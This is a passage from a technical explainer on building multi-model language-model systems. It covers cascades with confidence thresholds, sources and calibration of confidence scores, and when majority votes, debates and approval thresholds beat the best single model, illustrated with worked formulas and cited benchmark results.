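Jitkrittum and colleagues showed three such failures with image classifiers. In one experiment, the larger model was a specialist that had been trained on every dog picture in the training set but only a few percent of the other pictures. A confidence threshold sent it pictures of other things, on which it was less accurate than the small model. In another, some classes had random labels, so both models were at chance on them, yet the threshold still sent those pictures to the larger model. The last experiment trained both models on data in which some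 classes were rare, then tested them on a balanced set. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the small model's confidence didn't reflect that.

The remedy tested was a small network, trained on questions both models had already answered, that reads the first model's output and predicts how much the second model would improve on it. It did better than the threshold in all three settings, but offered little or no gain when the larger model was a good generalist. In one specialist test it also overfitted badly, despite having only two small hidden layers.

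### What shared difficulty costs an LLM cascade

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for the harm that shared difficulty does. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the gain over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates, is

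a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

AUROC₁ measures how well the cheap model's confidence score predicts whether the cheap model is right, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score predicts whether the strong model is right. If the cheap model is 70 percent accurate, the strong model is 85 percent accurate, and AUROC₁ is 0.8, the gain is 6.3 points when the score does not predict whether the strong model is right. If AUROC₂ is also 0.8, the gain falls to 2.5 points, because low scores then mostly indicate questions that are hard for both models.

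Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC₁ of 0.9 and gradually made them depend more on how many other models failed the question. The gain over random deferral at the first step of the cascade fell from 3.2–5.7 points to between −1.8 and 2.0, and it was negative on three of five benchmarks. A designer who tests only how well the scores identify the cheap model's mistakes would not notice the change.

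Real confidence scores gave more encouraging results. Bouchard built cascades from eight models, ranging from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and tested nine scores on mathematics, programming and factual questions. The best two-model cascade beat the best single model affordable at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average. A coordinator that split questions between two models at random would also get some of that gain, because a single model can't use a budget that falls between two models' prices.

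Training a score to predict the benefit of deferral, as Jitkrittum and colleagues suggest, had mixed results. A version that used embeddings of the question and answer beat the best plain token-probability score by 0.7 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by a similar amount on competition mathematics, but trailed it by 1.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Designers can start with the plain score and try the trained one on their pilot set.

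Adding a third model rarely helped. FrugalGPT's experiments used chains of three models without comparing them with the best pair. When Bouchard made that comparison, allowing three, four or five models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 cases and never added more than 0.43 points. Longer chains looked better on the questions used to set the thresholds, which suggests that the extra thresholds were partly fitting noise.

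### Setting the threshold

The designer can choose a confidence threshold using a pilot set of questions that both models have answered. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) does this for 2,100 grading decisions in education, computing the accuracy and cost that every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 would have produced. It then picks the cheapest threshold that stays within a small margin of the large model's performance. The procedure uses only the ranking of the confidence scores, so it works even when the small model is consistently overconfident, but it works poorly when the model gives nearly every answer the same confidence. This happened with Gemini Lite as the small model, and no threshold came close to the large model's performance.

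Bouchard proves that in a chain with several thresholds, the best setting must also make the last questions deferred at each threshold bring the same gain in accuracy per unit of extra cost. If deferring at one threshold brought a larger gain than at another, the designer could defer more questions at the first and fewer at the second, and gain accuracy for the same money. A search using this rule came within 0.12 points of the result from trying every combination.

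Deferring more cases can reduce accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a cascade that begins with its most accurate model and passes doubtful cases to less accurate ones. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first model deferred 20 to 30 percent of cases. For another type, every deferral rate tested made the results worse.

A threshold that works well on average can also miss a serious failure on one type of question. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that meets a 99 percent accuracy target across all questions but gets every question about one kind of drug interaction wrong. Designers should therefore check results by type of question, and always send some types to the strong model if errors there are too harmful. They should also repeat the test when the questions change, since *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades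 Under Data Perturbations* describes the reliability of confidence-based deferral on shifted data as largely unexplored.

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) offers a formal guarantee instead of a tuned threshold. For each question, it builds a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90 percent. The cascade accepts the cheap model's answer if the set has only one member and defers otherwise. At that setting, it accepts a wrong answer at this step on at most 10 percent of all questions. The error rate among accepted answers can be higher. If the cascade accepts the cheap model's answer on only half of the questions, as many as 20 percent of those answers could be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that live questions resemble those in the calibration set.

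### Combining routing with a cascade

A fixed chain wastes money on questions that obviously need the strong model. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) introduces cascade routing, which doesn't fix the order of models in advance. Before each step, the coordinator estimates the quality and cost of every combination of models that includes those it has already called. It scores each combination by quality minus λ times cost, as a router does, and then either stops or calls another model.

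Suppose a cheap model costs 0.5 and has an estimated quality of 0.5, while a strong one costs 1 and has an estimated quality of 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the strong model scores 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.70 and the cheap one scores 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the coordinator calls the strong model first. If the estimated quality of the strong model's answer then drops to 0.1, the coordinator can still call the cheap model and return its answer instead. With λ = 1, cost matters more, so the coordinator tries the cheap model first, as an ordinary cascade would.

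Dekoninck and colleagues also prove when a plain threshold is the best rule for a cascade. Each model's cost has to be the same for every question, and so does the estimated quality of any model that hasn't run yet. The coordinator also has to treat a chain of models as only as good as its last model. Real questions rarely meet these conditions exactly, because some need longer answers and some suit a particular model.

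The choice between routing and a cascade depends largely on how much useful information an answer gives the coordinator. The table shows performance averaged over a range of budgets. In the random mix, the coordinator divides questions between models without using the questions' content.

| Test | Random mix | Routing | Threshold cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes, with a perfect check on each answer | 40.5 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 54.1 |
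| Mathematics and programming, with the subject known | 45.2 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 58.2 |
| Multiple choice, Llama models | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma models | 61.7 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 64.8 |

For the software fixes, Dekoninck and colleagues let the coordinator run the benchmark's own tests, which a live system wouldn't have. The threshold cascade still did badly, because a pass-or-fail result leaves the coordinator only two settings. It can accept the first answer whether or not it passes, or keep calling models until one passes, even on problems that none of them can solve. For mathematics and programming, knowing the subject was enough to choose the right specialist, so waiting for an answer added nothing.

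The multiple-choice tests are closer to what most designers face, because the coordinator could judge answers only by token probabilities. In these tests, cascade routing beat ordinary routing by less than a point, and with the Gemma models the threshold cascade did worse than a random mix. A better confidence signal would probably help such a system more than a better rule for using it.

### Four sources of confidence

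The oldest signal is *token probability*. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer scores 0.60 and a 100-token answer 0.006. The usual correction is the geometric mean, which gives 0.95 for both but can hide one important token with a low probability. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one, perhaps the digit that decides the result, has a probability of 0.30, the mean is still 0.978. Using the lowest token probability instead would catch that case. In Bouchard's tests, it did better than the mean on TriviaQA and worse on programming, where a long answer has many harmless points of uncertainty.

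*Stated confidence* comes from asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model and takes almost no extra compute. A related method asks the model whether its answer is true and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False", so it requires access to those probabilities.

*Agreement among repeated samples* is the share of repeated answers that match. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but the extra samples can use up the savings from trying the cheap model first. In the example with prices of 1 and 10, five samples from the cheap model cost half as much as one answer from the strong model, though a coordinator can stop sampling early once the answers agree. Agreement is also misleading when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026)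 gives a case in which a model alternates between correct answers and its estimated confidence drops to 0.3.

A *trained probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state after the model has written an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) fitted a 2,305-parameter probe to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They compared it with other signals on about 10,700 answers, nearly all to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The table includes expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

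| Signal | AUROC | ECE | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | internal states and marked answers |
| Classifier reading only the text | 0.80 | 0.23 to 0.30 | marked answers |
| Token probability, short answer only | 0.80 | 0.11 | token probabilities |
| Token probability, whole output | 0.64 | not reported | token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | close to 0.5 | 0.07 | an extra line in the prompt |

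Stated confidence was among the best calibrated of these signals but the least useful for a cascade. The model was right about 80 percent of the time and stated a confidence close to that for nearly every answer, much like the imaginary router in the previous section that gave every question the same estimate. It used only eight different confidence values. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that recalibration can't fix this, because it adjusts the existing values without adding new ones.

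The probe, by contrast, ranked the answers well, but its scores were too low or too high as probabilities. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted about 65 percent of the answers, and 95 percent of those were right. Alves and Vermeersch describe its transfer to new datasets as modest, and its AUROC was only 0.62 on 164 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The text-only classifier is an option for models that expose neither internal states nor token probabilities.

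The best signal can also change when a model reasons before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares signals in 16 combinations of vision-language model and dataset. Token probability was the best calibrated signal in 13 of them when the models answered without reasoning, but agreement among samples was best in 13 when they reasoned first. This may be because a model that has just generated an argument for an answer will give that answer high probability whether or not the argument is sound.

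### How well recent models state their confidence

Larger reasoning models report their confidence much more accurately than the small Gemma model did. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds an average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right of 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. The other models also rounded to a multiple of 5 percent more often, in 91 percent of their reports compared with 61 percent for the reasoning models.

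ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, while others asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25 percent scores 0.1875.

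| Answers from | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| A human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The last row matters most for cascades, because a designer would put a small, cheap model like Flash-Lite first. Nearly all its stated confidences were either about 25 percent or at least 80 percent, and it was badly overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions. Larger models had better calibration scores than smaller ones in every family tested, so stated confidence tends to be least reliable in the small models a cascade depends on. The measure itself accounts for part of this pattern. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.67 between models'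 accuracy and their calibration scores (lower is better), and explains that a model that is right more often gets a better score even if its confidence is no more informative.

A cascade needs good calibration only in the confidence range where it accepts answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence on a five-level scale and found none of them well calibrated overall. But at the highest level, the calibration error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. On such questions, a coordinator could keep the answers to which GPT-5.2 gives its highest confidence rating and defer the rest. Calibration training can also help. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence ones, which a threshold can catch.

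### Choosing among candidates by confidence

A coordinator that already has several candidates could return the one with the highest confidence. If the candidates come from different models, it needs to recalibrate their scores before comparing them. Suppose model A's answers with 90 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time, while model B's answers with 75 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Without recalibration, the coordinator would choose A's answer, which is more likely to be wrong. Token probabilities aren't directly comparable either, because models differ in how sharply they concentrate probability and how they split words into tokens.

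*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a standard correction, a logistic regression fitted to 500 marked answers. It converts the raw score to log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and finds the numbers α and β for which

corrected probability = 1/(1 + exp(−(αz + β)))

best matches the marks. A designer would fit α and β separately for each model. For A, a raw score of 0.90 gives z = 2.20, and α = 0.5 and β = −0.25 bring it down to 0.70. For B, 0.75 gives z = 1.10, and α = 1.2 and β = 0.07 raise it to 0.80. The coordinator would now pick B's answer. The correction normally leaves the order of one model's own answers unchanged, so it helps in comparing models but not in choosing among repeated answers from the same one.

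When a model answers the same question several times, the likelihood it assigns to each answer can be a very poor guide to which one is right. In *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) took up to 40 answers per question from each of five small models and compared ways of picking one. Their method converts the final answers to embeddings, averages them and picks the answer closest to the average, so it measures agreement by meaning, whereas a vote counts identical text. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right.

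| Model and task | Samples | Highest likelihood | Likelihood adjusted for length | Majority vote | Closest to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, arithmetic | 40 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, arithmetic | 40 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, GPQA | 40 | 26.8 | 20.7 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B, GPQA | 40 | 21.6 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 29.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B, formal logic | 10 | 33.3 | 29.9 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
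| Llama3.2-3B, formal logic | 40 | 36.2 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 46.3 |

On arithmetic, picking Qwen's most likely answer got 45 percent right, while the vote got 97 percent. Qwen scored 89 percent when it answered once, taking the most likely token at each step, so choosing by likelihood was worse than not sampling at all. Length bias can't be the whole explanation, because adjusting for length made no difference. Nguyen and colleagues kept every output, including empty and broken ones, and some of those probably had high likelihoods. The gap also varied by model and was only 1.5 points for Gemma on the same task.

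On GPQA, the order reverses for two of the five models, and likelihood beats exact-match voting. The models wrote short answers there instead of choosing an option, and exact-match voting counts different wordings of the same answer separately. In one physics question, six of ten samples gave the right answer but wrote it in six different ways, so every answer had one vote. Agreement by meaning avoids that problem, and it beat likelihood on GPQA for all five models at 40 samples. Likelihood's advantage over exact-match voting on GPQA comes mostly from this splitting of votes.

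The formal logic result is harder to explain. These are multiple-choice questions, so differences in wording should matter little, yet likelihood scored twice as high as the vote with 10 samples and eight points lower than the vote with 40. The test has only 126 questions, and one small model's result at one sample size is a weak reason to prefer likelihood. A designer who wants to use likelihood should first discard empty and unfinished answers, then compare it with a vote on the pilot set.

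## When a majority vote beats the best model

A majority vote can be more accurate than any of its voters, but in the real pools from the first section it usually did no better than the best model. The classic argument for voting relies on assumptions that often don't hold for language models.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem on majority voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of which is right. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. The majority then becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows (using odd numbers to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100 percent.

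With three voters of accuracy p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three voters err independently and each is right with probability p = 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. With 11 such voters, accuracy reaches about 75 percent. When p is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. At p = 0.4, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time with three voters and about 25 percent with 11.

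Assuming that all the models are equally accurate leaves out the comparison a designer cares about, between the vote and the best model. Suppose the best model is right 90 percent of the time, two others are right 70 percent of the time, and all three err independently. A majority vote is then right 86.8 percent of the time, so adding the two weaker models lowers accuracy. If the weaker models were each right 80 percent of the time, the vote would be right 92.8 percent of the time. The vote beats the best model only if the weaker models are each right more than 75 percent of the time.

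Independence is the harder condition to meet. Models that never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes, because they learned from much of the same text and are given the same question. The Encyclopedia calls these shared influences common causes, which usually make voters' errors positively correlated.

### The limit set by shared errors

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* calculates how far voting can go when errors are correlated. It gives every model a score on every question:

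score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

U is a random number that all the models share on that question, representing something like how misleading the question is, and ξ is a random number specific to each model. Both follow the standard normal distribution. A model answers wrongly when its score falls below a cutoff. The *latent correlation* ρ (rho) sets how much of the score the models share.

For models with 80 percent accuracy, the cutoff is −0.84, because a standard normal number falls below −0.84 in 20 percent of cases. With endless voters, the models' individual parts average out, and the majority is wrong whenever √ρ × U is below −0.84. At ρ = 0.5, this means that U is below −1.19, which happens on 11.7 percent of questions. Voting therefore stops near 88 percent. The general formula for the error rate that remains is

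Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ)

where a is each model's accuracy and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value. At a latent correlation of 0.2, the same models could reach 97 percent, and at 0.8 only about 83 percent. A cleverer way of counting the votes wouldn't help, since the formula already assumes the best possible rule for combining them.

Published correlations often use the right and wrong marks instead of these hidden scores, and the two scales differ. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between hidden scores gives a correlation of only about 0.29 between marks. With that correlation, two models would both be wrong on 8.7 percent of questions, compared with 4 percent if they were independent.

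### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice results, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another set, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. A designer who picks the strongest model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

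Many later measurements convert the average correlation between marks, r, into a number of *effective votes*:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If a panel of models has two effective votes, its share of correct votes varies between questions as much as it would for two independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between votes, so when r is 0.1, even a thousand voters count as only about ten independent ones.

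Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On one dataset the panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8, while on another the panel scored 77.7 and its best member 84.2. Even when all nine models agreed on the first dataset, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Two established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and a simulated independent one, even with access to the answer key. However, the key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and they disagreed on many items, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

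Newer models show the same problem on questions with less room for dispute. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of the comparisons in the RewardBench test, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent voters would. These models were much less accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons also shown in the table.

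| Voters | RewardBench: average voter | Effective votes | Vote | PKU-SafeRLHF: average voter | Effective votes | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% | 65% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% | 71% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% | 68% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% | 67% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

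The eleven-model pool had the most effective votes on both tests but the most accurate majority vote on only one. On RewardBench, the extra variety did not make up for adding five much weaker models. The two best majority votes also differed in accuracy by only about seven pairs of responses out of 400 on RewardBench and seven out of 300 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Effective votes measure how much independent evidence a panel contains, so a designer still has to measure the vote's accuracy directly.

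Correlations can be higher still for numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. At that level, 30 models are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Averaging the estimates doesn't remove the errors because they tend to go in the same direction.

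### Choosing the voters

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if errors are independent, the best pool of voters of a given size contains the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model can improve the pool more than a strong one that repeats the mistakes of the models already chosen.

The paper's method builds the pool one model at a time. It starts with the most accurate model, then adds whichever model's answers provide the most information about the right answer beyond what the chosen models' answers already provide. It measures that information with *mutual information*, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. The method needs only a record of how the models answered questions with known answers.

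On 8,366 true-or-false medical statements, the selection method chose GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, followed by models from Qwen, Moonshot and Google, although the four most accurate models were all from OpenAI. This mixed pool of five had an error rate of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the five most accurate models. On general-knowledge statements, the best pool of six had an error rate of 14.1 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for the six most accurate models.

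These gains are real but small for the extra computation. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9 percent in one of the medical runs, so using five models lowered the error rate by roughly half a percentage point. The paper also combined the answers with a lookup table instead of a plain vote. For each pattern of answers, the table gives the verdict that was more often right in the marked data. Five true-or-false answers form 32 patterns, but 12 form 4,096. Larger pools did worse partly because many of their patterns were too rare for a reliable estimate.

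Choosing models for variety alone is a mistake. A version of the method that only penalised similar answers chose Llama-3.1-8B second, though that model was 66 percent accurate. This version's error rate never fell much below 17.3 percent. Kim explains why simple diversity scores mislead. One score counts the questions that two models don't both get right, and it ranked pools almost exactly by how inaccurate their members were. Once Kim accounted for accuracy, pools with fewer shared errors gained modestly more from voting.

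Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, gives a more direct test for adding a weaker model to a stronger one: count the questions the weaker model could rescue and those it could damage. In the first section's example, model B is right on 10 questions that A misses, and A is right on 16 that B misses, so A gets 6 more questions right overall. If a combined vote rescues 5 of the 10, it must damage fewer than 5 of the 16 to beat A alone, assuming it rarely changes the result when both models are right or both are wrong.

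A vote can manage this if each model answers several times and the weaker model's answers count for less. Suppose each of B's answers counts two-thirds as much as one of A's, and 90 percent of B's answers are Y and the rest X. If A splits 60 to 40 between X and Y, Y wins by 1.00 to 0.67. If A splits 90 to 10, X wins by 0.97 to 0.70, so B can overturn A only when A is unsure. Ali fitted a formula based on this idea to one set of science questions and used it unchanged on two other benchmarks. The rank correlation between its predicted gains and the real ones was 0.51 on the first and 0.84 on the second. The ordinary correlation between the models' marks predicted almost nothing about the gains.

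A designer without marked questions can get a weaker clue about which models make the same mistakes from how they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed responses from pairs of models to see how many patterns they shared. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.167 for the pairs that shared the most patterns and 0.086 for those that shared the fewest. There was no such difference when pairs were compared by similarity in meaning. They studied pairs rather than votes, so the method is better for shortlisting models than for choosing the final pool.

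Even a committee chosen in hindsight can gain little over the best single model. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked every possible committee from their 12 medical models. The best one had four members and scored 89.4 percent, 1.1 points above the best single model, at 3.1 times the price. In Kim's comparison, voting did somewhat better when the best model wasn't known in advance: choosing that model on half of the questions and testing it on the other half raised the share of three-model sets in which the vote won from 10 to 19 percent.

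### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Condorcet's theorem also gives a voter the same chance of being right on every question. Suppose instead that a model is right 90 percent of the time on 60 percent of the questions and 40 percent of the time on the rest, and that the coordinator takes a vote among repeated calls to it:

| Votes | Easier questions | Harder questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
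| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 24.7% | 69.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Adding votes makes the more likely answer win more often. Accuracy rises quickly on the easier questions and then levels off, but it keeps falling on the harder ones, where a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right. *Odds Law* proves in general that, for two-way votes like these, the error rate approaches the share of these harder questions as votes are added.

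The calls here are independent on any one question, but their errors have a correlation of 0.29 across all the questions because the calls succeed and fail on the same types of question. The correlation was about the same in the earlier example, where voting raised accuracy from 80 to 88 percent. A designer therefore can't predict from the correlation alone whether more votes will help.

The table assumes that all the wrong votes go to the same answer. When they are split among several answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large vote will select the right answer if it is more likely than any other single answer. Voting therefore helps if a model gives the right option 40 percent of the time and each of three wrong options 20 percent of the time, but it hurts if one wrong option gets the whole 60 percent.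 Manrique and colleagues found that models which miss a question usually choose the same wrong option, which suggests that the second case is common when different models vote.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, classifies every curve that a two-way vote among repeated calls can produce. For a question with accuracy q, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the chance of a right majority by

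C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1)

where C counts the ways to choose n + 1 of the votes. The last factor makes the change positive above q = 0.5 and negative below it. The middle factor shrinks with each step, but it shrinks most slowly for questions near 0.5. In the example, going from one vote to three adds 4.3 points from the easier questions and takes away 1.9 from the harder ones. Going from three to five adds 1.2 and takes away 1.4, so the curve turns down.

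Questions whose chances of a correct vote are equally far above and below 0.5 cancel exactly, however many votes the coordinator takes. For example, a group with 70 percent accuracy offsets an equally large group with 30 percent. Liu proves that majority-vote accuracy never falls as votes are added if, at every distance from 0.5, at least as many questions lie above as below. It never rises if at least as many lie below as above at every distance. If more questions lie above 0.5 at one distance and more lie below it at another, accuracy can change direction as votes are added. With finitely many types of question, it eventually settles into one direction, but Liu also constructs a mixture of infinitely many types for which it changes direction infinitely often.

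Liu cites a 2024 experiment by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's voting accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. A pilot study can miss this kind of reversal if it collects too few answers per question. Five answers per question are enough to estimate the accuracy of one, three and five votes, but not of 11 votes without further assumptions. Adding more questions makes those three estimates more precise but doesn't remove this limit.

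### When training helps one answer but hurts the vote

A model whose single answers are more accurate can produce a less accurate majority vote. In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) trained four small models on 2,000 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when a program confirmed that its final answer was right. They sampled 160 answers per problem from each model and took a majority vote. The table gives accuracy averaged over five mathematics and logic benchmarks.

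| Model | Gain in single-answer accuracy | Vote, untrained model | Vote, trained model | Vote, 16 separately trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.3 points | 51.3% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | 63.8% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 | 55.6% | 51.5% | 57.0% |

Training improved the accuracy of single answers for all four models but lowered majority-vote accuracy for three. It made the models give the same answer more often, including when that answer was wrong. The Llama model's error correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.46 during training. Its majority-vote accuracy peaked at 58.5 percent a quarter of the way through and then fell by seven points, while its single-answer accuracy kept improving overall.

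With 16 votes, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones on average, but with 160 votes they were 2.6 points behind. The results also varied between training runs, especially for the 3B model, so the average pattern is more reliable than any one row.

The last column shows a remedy from Williams and colleagues, who divided the same problems and training budget among 16 adapters (small sets of weights added to the original model) and took ten answers from each. The adapters shared fewer errors than repeated calls to the fully trained model, and their vote was better for all four models. A designer who rents models can't retrain them this way, but can test an older or less heavily trained version as a voter before assuming that the model with the best single answers is the right choice.

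### Debate compared with voting

In a *debate*, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, sometimes for several rounds. The system usually takes a vote at the end. Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate by comparing a vote of five agents before any debate with the final answers of three kinds of debate.

For Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 percent over seven benchmarks, the best form of debate 73.8 percent, and a vote without debate 76.9 percent. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent. For both models, the initial vote raised the average score, and debating then lost some of that gain.

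The Qwen average depends heavily on two arithmetic benchmarks. On one of them, the vote scored 99 percent and two rounds of debate scored 76. On the other five benchmarks, debate averaged about 70.3 percent and the vote 69.1. The result is good evidence against assuming that debate helps, but it doesn't show that voting is better for every kind of question.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model in which each agent moves towards the answers it reads in proportion to how often they appear. Suppose an agent's belief has the weight of five answers, three right and two wrong, so it gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. It then reads five answers from agents like itself, of which three are right on average. Its new belief has the weight of six right answers and four wrong, which is still 60 percent. Some agents correct their mistakes and others abandon right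 answers, but the expected accuracy doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy also stayed nearly flat over the rounds.

The argument assumes that agents count one another's answers without judging them. An agent that can recognise better reasoning could improve through debate. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from changing right answers, debate beat the initial vote by a wide margin. They also tested a version that works without the answer key, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority. It improved on ordinary debate, but its average accuracy was still lower than the vote's.

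In one exception, debate beat the vote when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. Debate scored 84.2 percent on professional medicine questions, and the vote scored 82.4. On school arithmetic, however, with a different set of roles, the vote scored 93.7 percent and the best debate 89.0. These were small models, and a newer one may be better at evaluating other agents' arguments. A designer should still compare any debate with a vote on its opening answers, since the system has already generated them.

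### Thresholds other than a majority

A simple majority vote treats accepting something bad and rejecting something good as equally serious mistakes. When models vote on whether to accept a code change, for example, accepting a bad change may do much more harm than rejecting a good one. The coordinator can then require at least k approvals from n voters.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, choose k by minimising

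share of good cases rejected + κ × share of bad cases accepted

The weight κ (kappa) combines how common bad cases are with how harmful it is to accept them. If good and bad cases are equally common and a false acceptance is four times as harmful as a false rejection, κ is 4. If bad cases are instead a quarter as common as good ones, κ is 1.

Suppose that five independent reviewers each approve 80 percent of good code changes and 25 percent of bad ones:

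| Approvals required | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Loss at κ = 1 | Loss at κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Requiring a majority is best when κ is 1, but requiring four approvals is better once κ exceeds about 2.3. Requiring all five rejects too many good changes in either case.

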